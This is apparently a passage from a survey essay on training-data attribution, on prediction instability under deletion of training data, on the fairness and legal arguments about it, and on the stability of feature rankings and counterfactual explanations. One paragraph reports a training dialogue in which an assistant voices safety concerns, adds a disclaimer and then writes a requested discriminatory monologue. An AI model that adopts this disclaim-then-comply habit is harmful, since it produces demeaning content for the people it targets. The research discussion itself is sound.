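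Both algorithms add up the influences of individual examples, which is risky because deleting one example changes the influence of the others. If we add a second copy of the point (4, 1.5) to the worked example, the slope falls to 0.51. Deleting either copy raises the slope by 0.09, so the two influences add up to 0.18, but deleting both copies raises it by 0.49. When only one copy is deleted, the other still holds the slope down, so someone who tested only single deletions would conclude that neither copy mattered much.

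Adding up influences can also favor examples that repeat one another. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), small networks trained on the images with the highest individual influences did worse on handwritten digits and clothing than networks trained on randomly chosen images. The high-scoring selections left out entire classes.

Retraining shows how often the sums are wrong. With BERT features, Yang and colleagues' method returned a set of training examples for 90% of tweets, but deleting the set and retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%. With word counts as features, the gap was smaller, at 99% and 91%.

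If retraining confirms that removing a set of examples changes the prediction, the size of that set is only an upper limit on the number of deletions needed, because a smaller set may exist. A failed search is weak evidence that no such set exists. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small set is a sign that the prediction is fragile, though they say they have not formalized or tested that idea.

The size of the smallest flipping set is also a different measure from the instability of an input, which counts only single deletions. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and only one of them would flip a prediction if removed. The smallest flipping set has size one, the worst possible, but the instability is only 0.0001. A prediction that takes two deletions to flip has an instability of zero, even if thousands of different pairs would flip it. Set size is the better guide if someone might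 choose which examples to remove, and instability is better if examples go missing by chance.

A training set of 1,000 examples has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets of size ten. With so many subsets, the most influential one will look impressive even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) therefore treats the maximum influence as a random quantity and examines when it exceeds what sampling variation alone would produce.

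### Attribution in large models

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from predicted probabilities, much as a classifier chooses a label, so the same methods apply. The most common test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data and compute the rank correlation between the predicted outputs and the retrained models' actual outputs. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), such tests typically take hundreds or thousands of retrainings.

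The measured effect of deleting an example varies with the random seed, so *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends averaging it over many training runs. But in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues found examples that drastically change the spread of outcomes across runs without necessarily changing the mean, so an average can miss their effect.

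*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixed the seed and the order of the data, and asked how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. Its method differentiates the final loss backward through every step of training, so it doesn't require the loss to be convex or the optimization to be finished. When a random 1% of the training data was removed from a small image classifier, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing.

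This large improvement shows that the earlier failures came mostly from poor approximations of the derivative. The method still extrapolates along a straight line, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. It also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures don't. Tracing each prediction takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by tracing weighted combinations of predictions and reconstructing the individual influences from them.

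Removing 1% of a training set usually means removing hundreds of examples. The most direct recent evidence on deleting single examples comes from *LoRIF* by Li, Le and colleagues (2026). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,024 passages, then retrained it with each of 50 passages deleted in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in all. Their influence estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, which is much better than chance but too weak to trust the position of any one example in the ranking. Repeated retraining was not feasible for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so there they checked only whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely, which does not measure the effect of deleting them.

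Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test with known answers by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. When one document taught each fact, TRAK, a popular attribution method, recovered about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it recovered less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the questions reduced this share to almost zero.

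Part of the problem was the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss contains the factor $1-p$. At $p = 0.99$ that factor is 0.01, so once the model has learned the words that state a fact, they contribute almost nothing to the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and tested TRAK on an existing set of factual questions. Deleting the documents this modified version ranked highest and retraining cut the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% for the original version.

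One benchmark rewards a method for finding every document that states a fact, which isn't quite the same as measuring each document's influence on a prediction. If 50 training documents state the fact, deleting one should change the prediction very little, so a low influence score for each may be correct.

### Is a list of influential examples an explanation?

If the estimates were perfect, a user could use a list of influential examples to decide which records to check. *Influential Instances* recommends reviewing the most influential ones first when looking for data errors, since mistakes there do the most damage. Yang and colleagues imagine a student who disputes an automated essay grade by arguing that the few essays it depended on had the wrong marks.

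A list of influential training examples doesn't show what they have in common or how the model used them. *Influential Instances* calls a bare table of the top ten "not very useful" and instead fits a small decision tree that predicts influence from the examples' features. For one penguin, the tree showed that training examples of heavy penguins with deep bills had mattered most, which comes much closer to explaining the prediction. A short list can also exaggerate the importance of its members. If it takes 151 deletions to change the predicted label of a film review, the top ten examples did not determine that label. For generated text, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that a passage's features may not correspond to any single training example.

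Influential training examples often look unrelated to the case being predicted, sometimes for good reason. In logistic regression, an example's influence grows with its own loss, so outliers can affect many predictions. Influence also depends on a kind of similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the data vary little, which a person can't see by comparing two images. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made their model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

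Choosing examples that look relevant would not solve this, because they can have less effect on the model's answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues compared an older influence method with one that retrieves examples whose internal representations resemble the query's. A language model acting as judge rated the second method's examples as more relevant (2.83 against 2.49 out of 5), but they had only about a quarter of the effect on the model's answers that the influence method's examples had. Two influence methods ranked the same training dialogue first for many questions on sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal negligence claim. In the dialogue, the assistant voices safety concerns, adds a disclaimer, and then writes the discriminatory monologue that the user asked for. Li and colleagues think the model may have learned a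 general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. If so, that habit is the explanation, but a person had to read the dialogue to propose it.

An example can also look unrelated because the estimate is wrong. The judge rated the top example from Li and colleagues' own method as completely irrelevant for 18% of queries. Some of those examples may have affected the prediction in ways that aren't apparent, and others may be errors. A user can't tell which without retraining the model. Even retraining may not settle the question for a deep network, because deleting an example can flip a prediction just by disturbing the course of training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially in sensitive settings. For example, if a bank told a rejected applicant which past applicant the decision supposedly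 depended on, it would be disclosing a stranger's record based on an estimate that may be wrong.

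## Why would instability undermine interpretation and trust?

How much instability matters depends on why someone is looking at a model. A scientist may want to learn about the world from it, while a rejected loan applicant may only want to know why it rejected her. The oldest arguments for requiring stability come from statistics, where the aim is usually to learn about the world, and they only partly apply to the applicant's case.

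### A pattern that vanishes may be noise

The statistician Bin Yu made stability one of three principles for drawing conclusions from data, alongside predictability (checking results against reality) and computability. In *Veridical Data Science* (2019), she and Karl Kumbier call it "a prerequisite for knowledge". Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, a paper Yu co-wrote, turn the principle into a rule: "one should not interpret parts of a model which are not stable" under appropriate changes to the data or the model. The reasoning is roughly this:

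1. A real pattern in the world would still show up if the data had been slightly different.
2. The pattern that this model has found disappears when the data change slightly.
3. So the pattern may be an accident of this dataset, and nobody should report it as a fact about the world.

Murdoch and colleagues apply the rule to sparse models. If a small change in the data changes which features the model uses, they advise against interpreting the weights on those features.

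Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers and wants to predict who will repay by using a cutoff on a single feature. A cutoff on income misclassifies 100 borrowers, a cutoff on savings also misclassifies 100, and the lender breaks ties in favor of income. Both rules misclassify the same 80 people, and each misclassifies 20 more whom the other gets right. If the lender deletes any one of the 20 people whom only the savings rule misclassifies, that rule makes 99 mistakes and the lender chooses it instead. Deleting one borrower at random therefore has a 2% chance of changing which feature seems to matter.

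The original rule is not evidence that income predicts repayment and savings don't, as a single deletion can show. Both features are informative, since each rule classifies 90% of borrowers correctly. The more general finding that better-off people repay more often holds after every deletion. Instability can therefore mean that a claim is too specific rather than baseless.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a real pattern would survive a small change in the training data, because rare patterns often don't. If only one interview in a verbal autopsy dataset describes a death from rabies, deleting it removes everything the model could have learned about rabies, even though the link between the symptoms and the disease is real. But nobody could tell from that one interview whether the pattern was real or a fluke, so the rule is sensible when the model is the only evidence.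 Where a model's accuracy is in doubt, Murdoch and colleagues recommend checking its interpretation by other means, such as a new experiment.

Stability also can't reveal errors that run through the whole dataset. If a bank has repayment records only for the people it approved, every leave-one-out model is trained on data with the same gap. Deleting examples is only one way to check stability. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the principle to the entire analysis, including the choice of charts, and recommends checking stability as often as resources allow.

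### Explaining a model or learning about the world

An explanation can be correct even if a slightly different model would need a different one. In the example above, the lender can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that her income was below the cutoff, even though a model trained without one of the borrowers would have used her savings instead. The explanation is also useful because she can check whether the lender has her income right.

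Murdoch and colleagues describe this distinction as one between predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the real relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. They note that descriptive accuracy can matter more when someone is auditing a model, for instance for fairness. If a bank's model penalizes applicants of one race, the auditor needs to know, even if another training set would not have produced the same penalty. An auditor who strictly followed the rule against interpreting unstable parts might have to ignore the penalty.

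The rule fits better with the paper's own definition of interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract knowledge about relationships in the data. An unstable model is a poor source of that knowledge, however well we understand the model. Someone who only wants to know what the deployed model did doesn't need stability.

People often use explanations of one model to predict what the next one will do. The rejected applicant might spend a year raising her income, only to find that the lender has retrained the model and now looks at savings. The explanation of her rejection was correct, but it was good advice only if the next model resembled the old one. A regulator who approves a lending system after studying one version of it takes the same risk.

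### A minimum condition

Soloff and colleagues ask for less than Murdoch and colleagues do. They treat a returned label as a claim that the true label is that one, and a returned set of labels as a claim that the true label is somewhere in the set. Two such claims contradict each other only if the sets have no label in common. The argument for requiring a method to avoid contradictions can be put like this:

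1. If two sets share no label, at least one of the two claims is false.
2. Deleting one training example at random usually leaves almost all the evidence in place.
3. So a method that often contradicts itself after a deletion is making claims that are stronger than its evidence supports.
4. A method that does this isn't a reliable guide to what the data show, so it shouldn't count as interpretable.

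Soloff and colleagues describe non-contradiction as a "minimal notion of stability that we should require any interpretable method to satisfy". They acknowledge that it may look too mild, since two large sets of labels pass if they share just one, but respond that standard classifiers, which return one label, often fail even this test.

A classifier that ignores its training data or always returns every possible label is stable but useless. Stability can still be necessary for interpretation and trust without being sufficient.

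Near-ties are a better objection. When deleting training data flips the label of a nearly tied case, the two labels contradict each other, but the probabilities before and after both show that the case is about even. The flip may just reflect uncertainty about the case. Someone who sees the probabilities has no reason to distrust the model, and might trust it less if it gave one label a high probability.

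Soloff and colleagues could accept most of this objection. They care about the final output because users base their decisions on it, and for a near-tie they would return both labels, which makes the uncertainty visible. The objection also doesn't cover the confident flips that Black and Fredrikson found, such as the one for the self-employed woman in the census data, because the model's probabilities didn't indicate that her case was close.

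One might also object that the condition permits too much. One-nearest-neighbor bases each prediction on just one other person's record, yet its predictions almost never change when a training record is deleted, because only deleting the closest record can change a given prediction.

### Decisions that depend on a stranger

Black and Fredrikson object to that kind of dependence even if only one deletion out of thousands would reveal it. Their argument is about fairness:

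1. A decision with serious consequences for someone should rest on reasons that bear on her case.
2. Whether an unrelated person's record happened to be in the training data doesn't bear on her case.
3. Without that record, the decision would have gone the other way.
4. So the decision rests partly on chance, and it is arbitrary.

The argument is about whether anyone can justify the decision to the person it affects, so it doesn't depend on either of the aims discussed above. A perfectly accurate explanation might only make the lack of justification easier to see. Black and Fredrikson limit the argument to cases where the outcome matters to people's lives and the decision must be consistent to be justified. They think arbitrary predictions may be acceptable if either condition is missing.

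A prediction's dependence on a single training example is much more troubling when that example is unrelated to the case being predicted. A doctor may recognize a rare disease because she once saw a single patient with it. She would have missed the diagnosis without having seen that patient, but the earlier case is a good reason for the diagnosis. One-nearest-neighbor can sometimes offer a similar reason, namely that the most similar past applicant defaulted. The 39-year-old man in the census data had no such connection to the woman whose prediction changed.

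One could also question whether a decision rests partly on chance just because it would have gone the other way with different training data. If a parliament passes a tax by one vote because an opponent was ill that day, nobody's tax bill is arbitrary as a result. A person owes the tax because of the law and her income, and the illness only helps explain how the law came to pass. A bank could likewise reply that it rejected the applicant because of her debts, and that the stranger's record only helped set the rule.

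The analogy with a close vote is imperfect. Citizens accept the result because they accept the procedure, but a loan applicant's only reason to accept a bank's model is that it predicts repayment. If an equally accurate model would have approved her, the bank can't justify choosing the one that rejects her by pointing to its accuracy.

Creel and Hellman, whose 2022 work on algorithmic decisions is a main target of Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), make the more radical objection that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A lender does wrong if it rejects someone because of her race, or breaks a promise about the criteria it will use. But if its model is merely worse than it could be at finding good borrowers, the lender has failed to serve its own interests, and it has no duty to applicants to pursue its profits efficiently.

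They make an exception where some other right requires reasons, and one of Black and Fredrikson's cases fits it well. Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, and they have used face matches as evidence. If a match depends on whether an unrelated person's photograph was in the training data, a defendant could argue that the evidence reflects chance rather than facts about the case. This argument is stronger than the one about the car loan, because the suspect has a right to a reason.

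The fairness argument also assumes that the model's output determines the decision, but when a person makes the final choice, she may override the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers had gathered almost no evidence on whether arbitrariness in models carries through to such decisions.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires lenders to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2021, Black and Fredrikson cited an interpretation that requires a lender to be able to trace its decision to relevant details of the application. They inferred that a decision would infringe the applicant's rights if it seemed to depend on which examples happened to be in the training data.

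The Court of Justice of the EU has since spelled out the right without going that far. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must also be able to understand it well enough to contest the decision, so giving her only a complex formula isn't enough.

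All of this concerns the deployed system. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the scoring company had given the woman false information, which showed her credit as very good although the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. That would be a failure of descriptive accuracy, unrelated to stability. A lender could apparently comply by explaining its criteria correctly, without checking whether a slightly different training set would have reversed the decision.

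Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. The provisions that the EU didn't postpone have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the rules on those high-risk uses start on December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, so Article 86 may have little practical effect until then.

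The GDPR may also change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for amending it, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Legal scholars had paid little attention to the narrower problem of arbitrary model choice when *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) examined it under Canadian antidiscrimination law.

### Can consistency do harm?

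Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a moral problem at scale. They use the term "algorithmic leviathans" for automated systems that make uniform judgments across much of a sector. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model can try another employer, but if every employer uses that model, she is likely to be rejected everywhere, and making the model more consistent would only make this more likely.

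Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If all five use the same model, 10% of creditworthy applicants are refused by every lender. If their errors are independent, one in 100,000 is. Real lenders fall between these cases. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites a finding that outcomes can become uniform even when different algorithms share only some of their components.

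Hedden and Raghavan reply that this reasoning fails for jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, whatever algorithms the employers use. In their example, two firms hire one person each from three candidates. If we know nothing about the algorithms and treat their rankings as random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share a ranking or each has its own. They grant that separate algorithms would help an applicant if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but then there would also be more jobs.

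That concession matters for the car-loan applicant because lending is often closer to the threshold case. A bank can usually approve one more good borrower without turning another away, so the reply is more convincing for hiring than for lending.

Hedden and Raghavan also think a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because outcomes depend on one ranking. They accept that employers using several equally good algorithms pool more information than employers who all use one of them. A single system that combines those algorithms could do as well or better, but they aren't sure this is practical.

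Requiring stability doesn't by itself create the uniformity that Creel and Hellman fear. Two banks with different customers and different algorithms can each have a model that barely changes when one record is removed from its training data, and still disagree about the same applicant. Stability makes their predictions more alike mainly when they use similar algorithms and nearly the same data.

The remedy Creel and Hellman recommend conflicts more directly with consistency. They would keep several good models and pick one at random for each decision, so that no one is rejected everywhere because of the same error. This works only if the models make different errors. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that structural biases can lead all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky. The public may also object to random choice. People surveyed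 for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) strongly opposed randomizing outcomes, but they also strongly opposed simply using one of the good models.

Gur-Arieh and Lee proposed in 2025 that the choice between consistency and diversity should depend on the application. As Ganesh and colleagues summarize it, diversity is better when the judgment is normative or many actors are deciding, because it prevents blanket rejections. Consistency is better when the judgment is factual or there is a single actor, because it maintains trust, even if the choice of model was arbitrary. Diversity therefore suits hiring, which has many employers and no single correct idea of a good employee, while consistency suits a single agency checking a factual condition.

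Other cases fit both descriptions. Whether a scan shows a tumor is a factual question, but many hospitals read scans. A patient would want her own hospital's answer not to depend on a stranger's record in the training data, and might still want a second hospital to use a different model, in case the first hospital's model is consistently wrong.

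## Do explanations survive changes in the training data?

An explanation can change completely while the predictions it explains stay the same. So a lender that has checked whether its predictions are stable still knows little about whether its explanations are. Apart from lists of influential training examples, the explanations researchers have studied most are rankings of features by their importance to the model, and statements of what a person would have to change to get a different answer.

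### The same predictions from different features

Suppose a lender has two records of each borrower's income, one from the application form and one from a payslip. They agree for 999 of its 1,000 borrowers. For the last borrower, who repaid his loan, a typing error turned 60,000 into 20,000 on the form. The lender predicts repayment for anyone with an income above 40,000, using whichever record results in fewer mistakes. Using the payslip results in 100 mistakes and using the form results in 101, so the lender uses the payslip. If the lender deletes the borrower with the typing error from the data, both records result in 100 mistakes, and the software breaks the tie by choosing the first column, which is the form.

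The deletion moves all the importance from the payslip to the form. Both models still make the same decision for every applicant whose two records agree, so if all new applicants have matching records, no predictions change. The swap is harmless here because the decision depends on income either way. It would matter more if the second feature were a neighborhood code that closely tracked income, because an auditor could find that the model relied entirely on neighborhood or not at all, depending on whether one borrower's record was in the training data.

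Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can always be faithful, stable and complete. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the importance of each feature in the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. If one good model relies more on the payslip and another more on the form, a single ranking can't be faithful to both unless it leaves that pair unordered.

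They also explain why such pairs of models exist. If two features play symmetrical roles in the population, swapping them inside a model swaps their importance and leaves the average loss unchanged. Individual predictions are certain to stay the same only if the features are identical. If the features are merely correlated, people whose values for the two differ may get different predictions.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that good models disagree about importance, so how much it matters in practice depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They used SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributes, and retrained with different random seeds rather than different data. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes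 one cause of instability in models that add decision trees one after another. The choice between two correlated features is nearly arbitrary, but whichever one the model uses first gains importance as later trees build on it.

Averaging each feature's importance over many retrained models gives a more stable ranking, with ties between interchangeable features. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features carry information, but less useful to a rejected applicant, because the average may not describe the model that rejected her.

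Another option is to report the range of a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set, but this range also depends on the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) computed it for 500 bootstrap resamples of an artificial dataset. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature essential to every good model. The paper therefore combines results across resamples as well as across models. Bootstrap resampling changes the data much more than a single deletion does, but *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says that replacing a single observation can also alter a feature's importance.

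### How steady are feature rankings in practice?

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested whether explanations survive changes in the training data, using tabular benchmarks with 71 to more than 50,000 examples. They randomly split each dataset 100 times, training on 70% of the examples and testing on the other 30%. For each split, they ranked the features in up to 14 ways, including by the weights of linear models, by each feature's contribution to the splits in decision trees, and by several methods for explaining neural networks.

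They then measured how well the top of the rankings agreed, for lists of up to 30 features. Suppose the top three features are income, savings and debts after one split, and savings, income and age after another. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. Average overlap compares the top one, then the top two, then the top three, and averages the shares in common:

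$$\frac{1}{3}\left(0 + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.56 .$$

A third measure, a version of Kendall's tau, compares the order of pairs of features.

Agreement was generally low, and lower for classification than for regression (predicting a number). It varied greatly between methods. On one genetic dataset, a random forest whose importance scores came from shuffling each feature in turn had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. On several datasets, the models were about equally accurate but differed widely in how stable their rankings were.

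Gan and colleagues also found that the rankings were notably less stable than the predictions. This comparison is rough because the two scores use different scales. For classification, they measured a prediction's stability by $e^{-\text{entropy}}$, where entropy measures how evenly the predicted labels are spread across splits. A prediction split evenly between two labels still scores 0.5, whereas two rankings with nothing in common have an overlap of 0. Still, one would expect rankings to be less stable than predictions if correlated features often trade places.

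Within a dataset, more accurate methods did not generally give more stable rankings. Accuracy and stability had a statistically significant relationship in only two datasets, and in one of those it came from neural networks that did poorly on both. Across datasets, no single method gave significantly more stable rankings where it was more accurate, but with so few datasets per method, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

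Simple models did not reliably give more stable rankings either. Linear and tree-based methods did well overall, but no method was best on every dataset, and random forests sometimes gave more stable rankings than simpler models. A developer who picks a simple model for its transparency still has to check whether its rankings are stable.

These experiments changed the training data far more than a single deletion does. Two random 70% samples share, on average, 70% of their examples, so with 10,000 examples in total, switching samples replaces about 2,100 of the 7,000 training examples. The low agreement shows how much a ranking depends on the sample, but it is only weak evidence of how often removing one person would change the ranking.

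Linear models looked much better in an earlier study, Guidotti and Ruggieri's *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018). They trained 50 models per setting on each of ten datasets, each on nine tenths of the data. They compared decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear models by the set of features each one used. Linear models were the most stable but least accurate, and decision trees were the least stable.

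Part of this advantage comes from the measure. Guidotti and Ruggieri counted a linear model as using every feature with a nonzero weight, and many linear methods give nearly all features some weight. Such a model counts as using the same features every time, even if their order of importance changes. When they compared the order of the weights instead, the linear method that drops features was generally more stable than one that keeps them all.

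The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison between models. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 190 pairs of random seeds. Over all 47 features, the linear model's rankings were the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for models made of many trees. But the tree models had the most stable top fives, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80. Most of the 47 features barely mattered, and the tree models ordered those almost at random, which lowered their correlations over the full list. Top-five similarity is the more relevant measure for someone who reads only the top of the list. A neural network's top fives had a similarity of only 0.38, which means that two runs typically shared two or three of the five features.

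### "You would have been approved if ..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different answer, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been 40,000". To find one, an algorithm usually looks for the input closest to the applicant's own that the model would approve. If $f(x) \ge 0$ means approval and $x_0$ is the rejected application, it solves

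$$\min_x \|x - x_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x) \ge 0 .$$

The closest input that would be approved lies right at the decision boundary, so the applicant is told to make changes that would only just qualify her. If retraining raises the cutoff from 40,000 to 40,500, she can do what the lender advised and be rejected again.

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues measured how often this happens after a single deletion. For each dataset, they trained a neural network, computed counterfactuals, and trained 100 more networks, each with one random example removed from the training data. They then trained another 100 that differed only in the random seed. The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that the new networks rejected, first for a method that minimizes straight-line distance and then for Stable Neighbor Search, which Black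 and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Minimum distance, one deletion | Minimum distance, new seed | Stable Neighbor Search, one deletion | Stable Neighbor Search, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% | 0% | 6% |
| Seizure | 64% | 77% | 2% | 13% |
| Fetal heart recordings | 48% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Home equity credit | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
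| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 0% | 4% |

Ordinary predictions are much more stable than counterfactuals. In Black and Fredrikson's experiments on leave-one-out unfairness, only 7% of German Credit predictions flipped in at least one of 100 deletions, whereas here an average deletion invalidated 36% of the counterfactuals. The two papers may have used different networks, but a gap this large is expected for points placed next to the decision boundary.

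Moving a counterfactual farther past the decision boundary makes it more stable for a linear model. This may not work for a deep network, because the boundary can bend, and a point that moves away from one part of it may approach another. Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual's distance from the original input explained at most 17% of the variation in how often retraining invalidated it. Stable Neighbor Search instead starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. The theorem that motivates it covers only changes to the network's last layer and doesn't directly limit how many counterfactuals fail, so the low failure rates in the table are experimental results and not guarantees. On the home equity data, the method also increased the average distance a person had to move, from 0.11 to 1.71.

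### When people ask for their data to be deleted

Deletion is a practical concern because the GDPR lets people ask companies to erase their data. If a lender retrains its model after such a request, the change may invalidate advice the lender has already given to someone else.

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, looked for the deletion requests that would invalidate the most counterfactuals. One of their algorithms finds the record whose deletion invalidates the most, refits the model without it, and repeats. On home equity and law school data, deleting five records chosen this way invalidated up to 95% of the counterfactuals from a linear model (the paper's abstract gives the number of records as two). For a model that approximates a very wide neural network, it took about nine deletions. Deleting random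 records always invalidated far fewer counterfactuals, so the 95% figure shows what could happen but is a poor forecast of the effect of ordinary requests.

A lender can prepare for the worst case by looking for a counterfactual that would survive any $k$ deletions. Checking every combination would take far too many retrainings, so Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation*, estimate the effects with influence functions. For a candidate $x$, they add up the $k$ most harmful influences and require that

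$$f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst } k} \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta) \;\ge\; \delta ,$$

where the margin $\delta$ allows for errors in the estimate. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that a suitable $\delta$ makes any solution valid after every possible deletion of $k$ records. The extra distance, compared with an ordinary counterfactual, is at most $kC/(n\|\hat\theta\|)$ for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $n$. Protection against a fixed number of deletions therefore becomes cheaper as the dataset grows.

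In their experiments, nearly all of these counterfactuals for logistic regression survived the random deletion of up to 5% of the training data. They were about 65% farther away than ordinary counterfactuals on German Credit and about 10% farther on Adult. However, Krishna and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero and didn't test the most harmful deletions, so the experiments don't show how well the method would do in the worst case. Their theorem for nonlinear models needs assumptions that they admit are strong for neural networks, and their experimental results for neural networks varied by dataset.

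### What do the newer guarantees cover?

Researchers claim that many methods produce counterfactuals that survive a change of model, but they mean different kinds of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six of these methods on the same neural networks and four tabular datasets. They changed the networks in eight ways, including deleting 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, resampling it, changing the seed and slightly altering the trained network's parameters. A standard method with no protection against model changes produced counterfactuals that survived between 52% and 68% of these changes, depending on the dataset.

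One method, APΔS, comes with a probabilistic guarantee that its counterfactuals will survive small random changes in the parameters. On breast cancer data, 94% of them survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new seed, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Small parameter changes were the mildest of the eight changes. They altered fewer than 1% of the networks' ordinary predictions, compared with 1.9% for random deletions and 4.6% for new seeds.

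BetaRCE, a 2025 method, is closer to what an applicant needs. The user specifies which retrained models are plausible, and the method samples some of them to estimate a lower bound on the chance that a counterfactual will survive. Kostrzewa and Zięba gave it 32 networks trained on resampled data and asked for at least 90% survival with 95% confidence. The survival rate exceeded 91% for every dataset and kind of change. A lender could instead sample models trained after random deletions, though the bound would not protect against deletions chosen to do harm.

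RobX has no such guarantee but did best. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived in every test. It moves a counterfactual toward an approved training example in a region where the model's output is steady. On home equity data, its less demanding version required changes more than twice as large as those from the standard method.

Two methods from 2026 also allow for a range of possible models. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, look for points where the predicted probability is high and varies little, and give probabilistic guarantees for them. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains an ensemble of plausible models and lets the user set the minimum average probability of approval. A lender could avoid the technical problem by promising to honor its advice for a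 fixed period, whatever its current model predicts.

### Changing the input instead of the data

Much research on the stability of explanations keeps the model fixed and changes the input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she applies again, and the advice may fail because she is older, even if the bank never retrains its model.

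One proposal is that the bank state the range of changes under which its advice holds. In an example based on German credit data, an applicant learns that she needs savings of 100 marks, and that this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Knowing this would help her plan, but the advice is based on one decision tree, and the bank could train a different one the next day.

The same distinction applies to SHAP. Günther and colleagues warn that SHAP values can be unstable when a model is complex, meaning that similar inputs may get quite different explanations. An experiment that retrains the model and compares SHAP rankings instead measures how much the rankings change after retraining.

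Neither kind of stability implies the other. In the example of the two income records, the payslip has all the importance for every applicant, so changing the input never changes the explanation, but deleting one borrower from the training data reverses it. One-nearest-neighbor shows the opposite pattern if the explanation is the past applicant whose label it copied. A random deletion will rarely remove that person, but a small change in the new applicant's income may make someone else the closest match.

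### Stable and wrong

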